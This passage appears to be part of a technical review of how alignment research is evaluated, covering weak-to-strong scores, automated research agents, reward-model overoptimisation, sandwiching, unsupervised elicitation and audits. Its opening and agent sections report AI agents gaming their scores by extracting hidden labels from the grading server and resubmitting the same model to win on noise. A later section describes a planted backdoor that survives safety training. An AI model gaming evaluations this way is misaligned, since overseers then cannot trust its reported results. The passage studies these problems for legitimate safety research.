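An agent could even extract a question's true label from the server by changing only its prediction for that question and checking whether the PGR rose or fell. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

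None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts, and new ones appeared after the researchers patched the environment. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified entries that used these shortcuts.

#### Transfer to other tasks

Because of these shortcuts, the PGR on new tasks is better evidence than the 0.97. The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to mathematics and coding, changing only their settings. The better one had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the human baseline. The other had 0.75 on mathematics but did worse than the weak supervisor on coding. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

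The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, within the margin of error. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. The trial leaves open whether such methods can work on production models, because it tested only one and, the team suspects, used too crude a way of getting the model's opinions.

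### Perfect benchmark scores as ceilings

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended this approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours on each behaviour, looking for ways to train a small open model to behave better. Each method could use about half an hour of computing on one GPU.

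The agents tried to close as much "headroom" as possible on three to five benchmarks for each failure. The formula is the same as for PGR, but the starting point is the model's own score before training, and the ceiling is a perfect score:

$$\text{headroom closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

On a benchmark that measures how often a model behaves well, the share of the gap closed is the share of the original failures that training removed. If 40% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) work on a model and a new method reduces this to 10%, the method has closed 75% of the gap.

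The overall score is the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which rewards balanced improvement. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the headroom on three benchmarks scores 43%, although the ordinary average is 63%. If it fails to improve one of them at all, it scores zero. The best methods scored as follows:

| Failure | Model trained | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
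| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

A perfect score has two advantages over a trained ceiling: bad training can't lower it, and no method can exceed it. But even an ideal model may be unable to reach it. If 10% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a model that always behaves correctly scores 90%. A method that raises the score from 50% to 80% has then closed 60% of the gap to a perfect score, but 75% of the gap to the best achievable score. A perfect score may also be out of reach when the labels reflect opinions on which people disagree.

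Chen and colleagues checked about 25 examples from each benchmark by hand and found the labels accurate. This check would catch a badly flawed benchmark, but if 5% of the labels were wrong, a random sample of 25 would contain no errors 28% of the time.

A model that is far from perfect can also get a perfect score, because a benchmark covers only some situations. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the methods on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top method did better than the untrained model. They also used Petri, an automated audit in which one language model invents situations meant to provoke bad behaviour and scores the response. The trained models did better on almost every failure. These results are good evidence that the agents did more than learn the quirks of particular benchmarks.

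The ten percentages are harder to compare with one another. The 26% for sycophancy and the 96% for reward hacking come from the same model but from benchmarks of unknown relative difficulty, and other rows involve different models. Chen and colleagues also chose, for each failure, the model with the most room for improvement, so their results may not carry over to models that already behave fairly well.

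#### What the training cost

The agents' methods had to pass a lenient check on general ability. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% interval on one of three tests was entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method could lower a score by more than ten points and still pass.

Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one drop could be due to chance, but ten out of ten are much less likely to be, even though the methods shared some starting models and the same 200 prompts. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

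The paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said that the methods worked "while preserving general capability". In the revised version, the wording is "largely preserving", and the title no longer includes "reliably".

#### The human baseline

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had published on at least one of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the team then implemented it and trained the model three times.

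The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the headroom and the agents' best method closed 67%. On sycophancy, they closed 12% and 26%. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the ability check scored above zero. This is weaker evidence against the human ideas than it seems, because the score is a geometric mean, so an idea that fails on a single benchmark scores zero.

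The researchers never saw a result, so they couldn't revise their ideas, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and could learn from each one. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison. They note that taking the best of so many noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards, and that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas with more time and better incentives.

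On average, the agents needed 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea. If they worked at an even pace, they would have tried at least 20 methods by then. A more informative test would let people see their results and try again, or compare the people's ideas with the agents' first attempts.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave agents a human idea as a starting point in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. The agents did about equally well in both cases. This suggests that their advantage came mainly from being able to run experiments and revise, which the human researchers could not do.

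Some agents tried to exploit noise in the scores. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of these attempts became a reported method.

#### A released model as a second ceiling

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5's best attempt closed 65% of the gap between that version and a perfect score on Petri. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

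The agent therefore closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, or 90% of the gap to the released model's score. The second figure is probably more useful for judging whether automated training can replace the usual kind, because it compares the agent's result with one that the usual training has achieved. But this comparison favours the agent, which tried over 50 solutions and optimised for this audit, while Anthropic's training had to prepare the model for everything its users might do.

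### From gradable tasks to tasks nobody can grade

Both studies used tasks on which a computer could score every attempt. Bowkis and colleagues argue that success on such tasks is weak evidence of success on the parts of alignment research that people cannot reliably grade. Suppose developers want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They can't reliably tell good designs from bad ones, so they train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which are easy to score. The agent might learn to predict these results very well and still design misleading experiments. Developers couldn't measure whether its skill at prediction had carried over to design, because that would require grading the designs.

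Bowkis and colleagues think researchers could get around this by learning enough about how models generalise to predict when a skill will transfer, or by finding better ways to judge the hard task itself. At present, people invent measures such as PGR, and agents optimise them. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that if agents later invent their own, any flaw that people miss in a measure will affect all the research that relies on it.

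Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They chose gradable failures partly because fixed benchmarks depend less on the fallible human judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues. They also point out that known failures such as deception matter in their own right, and that testing fixes for them is slow and takes up researchers' time. But their method can't help with a failure that has no benchmark, and they suggest training models to predict new failures before they appear.

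Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue, more ambitiously, that if agents can take over well-specified problems, people can spend more time on vague ones. They also argue that if agents working on a gradable task found a weak-to-strong method that worked in general, developers could use it to train agents on tasks that people can only judge poorly.

This last step depends on knowing that the method works in general, and the researchers' own results show why that is hard to establish. One method that did well on chat and mathematics made the student worse than its supervisor on code. The researchers discovered this because they had the right answers to the coding problems. On a task that nobody can grade, they would have had no score with which to detect the failure. EleutherAI similarly concluded from its replication that even when a model generalises as its developers hoped, they need a more reliable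 source of truth than ordinary human supervision to confirm it.

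## Tests in which the right answer is known

Researchers can get a reliable source of truth by building a test whose answers they know but withhold from the method. They can then measure how close the method gets, and hope it would do about as well on tasks that nobody can mark. The answers may come from another model, experts, labels that the researchers hold back, or faults that they planted.

### Reward models in place of people

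Developers who train a model against a reward model would like to know when to stop, because at some point the replies get worse in people's eyes even though the reward keeps rising. Measuring this with people would take fresh comparisons at many stages of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model instead:

1. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the gold reward model.
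2. They generated pairs of replies and recorded which reply in each pair had the higher gold score. This gave them 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept 10% for validation.
3. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these comparisons, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a language model against a proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

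The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They described the gold score with two formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting model's average gold score to zero. Then

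$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here α reflects how quickly the gold score rises and β how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Both constants are fitted to the data separately for each method and proxy. This β is different from the KL penalty coefficient in the RLHF objective.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, and for reinforcement learning it is α − β − β ln d, so

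$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n}=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad d^*_{\text{RL}}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

The gold scores at these peaks are α²/4β and βd*. To take an invented example, let α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning:

| KL | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.92 |
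| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.00 | 1.29 |
| 55 | 7.4 | out of reach | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | out of reach | 1.39 |

Best-of-n sampling needs about 147 samples per prompt to reach a KL of 4 and about 22,000 to reach a KL of 9, according to the usual formula. The highest of 22,000 proxy scores is nearly always higher than the highest of 147, so a developer who could see only those scores would rank best-of-22,000 above best-of-147, even though best-of-147 has the higher gold score.

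Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right at the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score, so it had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and concluded that KL is a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimised.

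For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors have to get worse as the replies become more unusual. For example, a proxy might learn from typical replies that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind account for most of β. Random errors would not explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance (both normally distributed), the gold score would still rise by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score.

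Retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons should help. If α and β stayed the same in each round and the distances added up, splitting the total distance into k rounds would add βd ln k to the gold score. In the example, four rounds would raise the gold score from its peak of 1.48 to about 3.5. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which is calculated from the fitted formula.

The main weakness of the experiment is that it uses a gold model in place of a person. People sometimes choose a reply that only looks right, so human labels can differ from what people want, and this setup leaves that problem out. The gold model and the proxies also had the same architecture. If they shared some errors, the experiment would understate how badly a proxy can fail with real people.

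#### More data, and methods without a reward model

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to measure the benefit of more comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each reached with best-of-n. The gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only 41%. Their theory also implies that the KL a developer can safely allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many would justify about 2.3 more units of KL.

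The slow growth is well supported, but the exact formula is less certain. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation, and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%. When Aouad and colleagues added noise to the labels, the plain logarithm fitted that proxy slightly better. They imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting replies that the original model had already produced, rather than training a language model against the proxies.

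DPO can still overoptimise, even though it trains no separate reward model. As its derivation showed, the trained policy contains an implicit reward, which DPO fits to the same limited comparisons. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues that found the same rise and fall with direct preference methods. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites a finding that a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter model when trained this way.

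### Whether reward-model benchmarks predict the trained model

Training a policy with every available reward model is impractical, so developers often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark, which measures how often the model picks the reply known to be better. Gao and colleagues guessed that two reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, and found weak evidence for it. Later studies suggest that whether this holds depends on how developers use the reward model.

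*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,865 prompts on which a reward model usually has to find the one good reply among four. The researchers then used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling on seven tasks. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the resulting performance was 0.87.

The benchmark was much less useful for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same model with 17 different reward models. The weakest reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different model family than the policy or were trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading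 that reward model. Best-of-16 may be easier to predict because it only chooses among a model's ordinary replies, while PPO can lead the model to write replies unlike any in the benchmark.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models that had nearly equal scores on the usual benchmarks. Both are language models that write out a reason before choosing a reply. RRM-32B scored 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1% on three benchmarks, and Qwen3-14B scored 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2%. When each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter model, the reward rose steadily in both runs. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

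The reasons the two models gave may explain this. In one example, a user says a presentation went terribly, and the better reply is the more sympathetic one. A reward model could choose that reply because it has bullet points and still be marked correct, but a policy trained on such verdicts would learn to write bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

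Lai and colleagues report that ordinary accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the trained policy, at 0.22 to 0.38 depending on the benchmark, while a stricter score that also required the right reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. But these figures come from only seven reward models, and one of them, RRM-32B, accounts for much of the difference. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. The stricter score also relies on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to write the reference explanations and judge whether the reasons match them.

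A benchmark score can rule out a bad reward model and may be enough for choosing one for best-of-n, but it poorly predicts which of several good reward models will produce the best policy under PPO. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls this difference between benchmark accuracy and policy quality the "proxy gap", and reports that its own scores track both best-of-n and PPO results better than earlier benchmarks.

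### Experts as the source of truth

In sandwiching, experts take the place of the gold model that Gao and colleagues used. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. For example, people without medical training might use a chatbot to answer clinical questions, and the researchers would score their answers against those of doctors. The researchers look for a procedure that brings the non-experts' answers as close as possible to the doctors' without a doctor's help. If one works, experts might later use it to supervise a model that knows more than they do. Debate experiments that hide a passage from the judge have a similar structure, with access to the passage in place of expertise. As in those experiments, a procedure is worth using only if the non-experts do better with it than by simply accepting the model's answers.

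The approach stops working once a model is better than the experts. Suppose doctors answer 90% of the questions correctly. Procedure A leads non-experts to the right answer every time, and procedure B leads them to whatever the doctors believe. Scored against the doctors' answers, A gets 90% and B gets 100%, so the worse procedure ranks first. Asking several doctors to recheck the disputed questions would correct some of their mistakes, but not those the whole profession shares.

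### Labels that the method never sees

Some questions have recorded answers that people can't reliably work out, so researchers can use them to test methods beyond human ability. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, whose writers had stated their gender. People correctly identified the man's post only 60% of the time, while a model trained without any labels was right about 80% of the time.

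Their method relies on what the model already knows. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together in the model's own view, by maximising

$$U=\alpha P-I$$

P is the sum of the log-probabilities the model gives each label, given all the other examples and their labels. I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked as true, and α sets the balance between P and I. Without I, the search may give every example the same label, because identical labels are very easy to predict. The search starts from a few random labels and adds or changes one at a time. It keeps changes that raise U, and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on the final labels.

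They held back the true labels during this process and used them only for comparison:

| Task | Comparison labels | Accuracy with those labels | Accuracy without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics | True | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | True | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Author's gender | True | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Choosing the better chat reply | One person's choice | 65.5% | 68.0% |

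Scores on the first three tasks were about one percentage point lower without labels. The last row is a weaker comparison, because each training label was one person's choice and reflected that person's quirks, while the test used the majority vote of four people.

The model also learned more from the labels that the search produced than from equally accurate labels with random errors. Wen, Ankner and colleagues suspect this is because the search's labels agree with the model's own understanding of the task. If they are right, the method will probably also reinforce any mistaken idea a model has of what counts as harmless.

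A later experiment compared two chat assistants based on Claude Sonnet 4, one trained with a reward model built without human labels and the other with a reward model built from Anthropic's production labels. The two did about equally well on average. The assistant trained without human labels was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code. This experiment had no answer key. Another of Anthropic's reward models scored the replies, so the result is only as reliable as those scores.

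#### A preference for poems about the sun

To show where the method fails, Wen, Ankner and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They gave a model pairs of poems, only one of which mentioned it, and asked which was better. The method did no better than guessing. They had designed the task to be impossible, since the instructions didn't mention the sun and the model's concept of a good poem has little to do with it.

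Few people would need a model to guess such an odd preference, but the same thing could happen whenever people want something other than what comes most naturally to the model, as is often the case in alignment. The search would still produce a consistent set of labels, and nothing in U would show that they described the wrong preference.

#### Tidy datasets

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual tests make methods of this kind look better than they are. In those tests, truth tends to be the most noticeable difference between examples, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that lacked each of these features and tried a range of methods that use no labels or only labels from a much easier task.

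Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the prompt for a mathematics problem said that a character agreed with one of the solutions. Extra punctuation reduced accuracy much less. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

Another test involved detecting malicious computer commands. In practice, most examples available for training would be harmless. When at least 99% were harmless, every method that learned from the examples scored below 0.75 on AUROC, where guessing gets 0.5. On mathematics, by contrast, some methods did as well as usual when given only wrong solutions, though they did worse when given only right ones.

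For the last problem, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods' scores for the opinions were nearly as extreme as those for the mathematics, so someone using the scores couldn't tell which questions the model could answer. Combining several methods helped in some cases but didn't reliably solve any of the three problems.

These results show that success on tidy data is weak evidence of success on messier data. They don't show that the method of Wen, Ankner and colleagues would fail in the same way, because Canavan and colleagues tested a related method that needs less compute and did no fine-tuning. However, they gave some of the methods an advantage. Training a probe without labels doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", so they used the right answers to choose the better direction.

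### Planted failures and audits

A developer who tests a model for safety usually doesn't know how many failures the tests have missed. Canale distinguishes three quantities. Observed alignment is what the developer measures with current tests, for example the share of known failures they have fixed. Audited alignment takes into account what an extra audit finds. True alignment is what the developer would measure if they knew every failure.

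Suppose a developer has found and fixed C failures, U others remain undiscovered, and an audit finds X of those. True alignment is C/(C + U), and audited alignment is C/(C + X). An audit can't find more failures than there are, so

$$X\le U\quad\Rightarrow\quad C+X\le C+U$$

$$\frac{C}{C+X}\ \ge\ \frac{C}{C+U}$$

Audited alignment is therefore an upper bound on true alignment. If C is 90, U is 30 and the audit finds 12 failures, observed alignment is 100%, audited alignment is 88% and true alignment is 75%.

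The proof assumes that everything the audit adds is a real failure. If the audit also reported 25 harmless behaviours as failures, X would be 37 and audited alignment would be 71%, which is below the true value. The bound can also fail if the auditors estimate a success rate from a sample instead of adding new failures to the list. If they pick the hardest cases, the model will look worse than it is.

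An upper bound can show that a model isn't good enough, but it can't rank two models. Suppose a second model also has 90 fixed failures, but its 60 undiscovered ones are harder to find, so the audit finds only 6 of them. Its audited alignment is 94%, higher than the first model's 88%, but its true alignment is 60%.

If the auditors knew what share of failures they usually find, they could estimate U. With a detection rate of 40%, 12 discoveries suggest 30 failures, and the estimate of true alignment is 75%, which is correct. To measure the detection rate, researchers can plant failures in a model and count how many the auditors find. But as Canale points out, planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. If auditors find 80% of the planted failures but only 40% of the natural ones, the developer will estimate 15 failures instead of 30 and put true alignment at 86%.

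Researchers who plant a failure also have to make sure that their knowledge of it doesn't help the method. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. Safety training that could use the trigger removed the behaviour with 128 to 256 examples, but without the trigger, the backdoor survived at four of the five sizes. A test that allowed the use of the trigger would have made the training look far more effective than it would be against an unknown backdoor.

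### Whether results carry over

Researchers can't directly check whether success in such a test carries over to tasks without known answers, but they can check whether results carry over between tasks with known answers.

The gold-model curves have held up fairly well. Aouad and colleagues used newer models than Gao and colleagues did, with a gold model more than ten times as large, and their theory and results fit the same early rise with the square root of KL. But they also treated a model's judgments as the truth, so their results are not evidence that people's preferences behave the same way.

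Evidence on moving from easy tasks to hard ones is mixed. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) had less encouraging results in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, which they estimated from the results of thousands of language models. Training on one level helped less at levels further from it, and sometimes made the model worse at distant levels than it had been before training. Some levels contained only about 75 to 130 questions, so the weak results may be partly due to a lack of training data.

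On most datasets, the same study found almost no relationship between how hard questions were for models and human measures of difficulty such as school grade. This is a problem for sandwiching, which uses the gap between non-experts and experts to represent the gap between experts and a more capable model. If the questions that are hard for models differ from those that are hard for people, a procedure that closes the first gap may not help much with the second.

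Transfer can also depend on the model in ways that are hard to predict. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe only on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to detect malicious commands. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, higher than any of the other methods when nearly all of their training examples were harmless. On the 8-billion-parameter version, it reached only 0.67. A researcher who tried only the larger model might have concluded that the method transferred well.

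Developers can make a test more informative by including the difficulties they expect in real use, as Canavan and colleagues recommend. They can also run several tests, but Bowkis and colleagues warn against counting the results as independent, since tests often share assumptions and methods. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each of five tests. Its chance of passing all five is about 0.03% if the tests are independent, but still 20% if they all miss the same thing.
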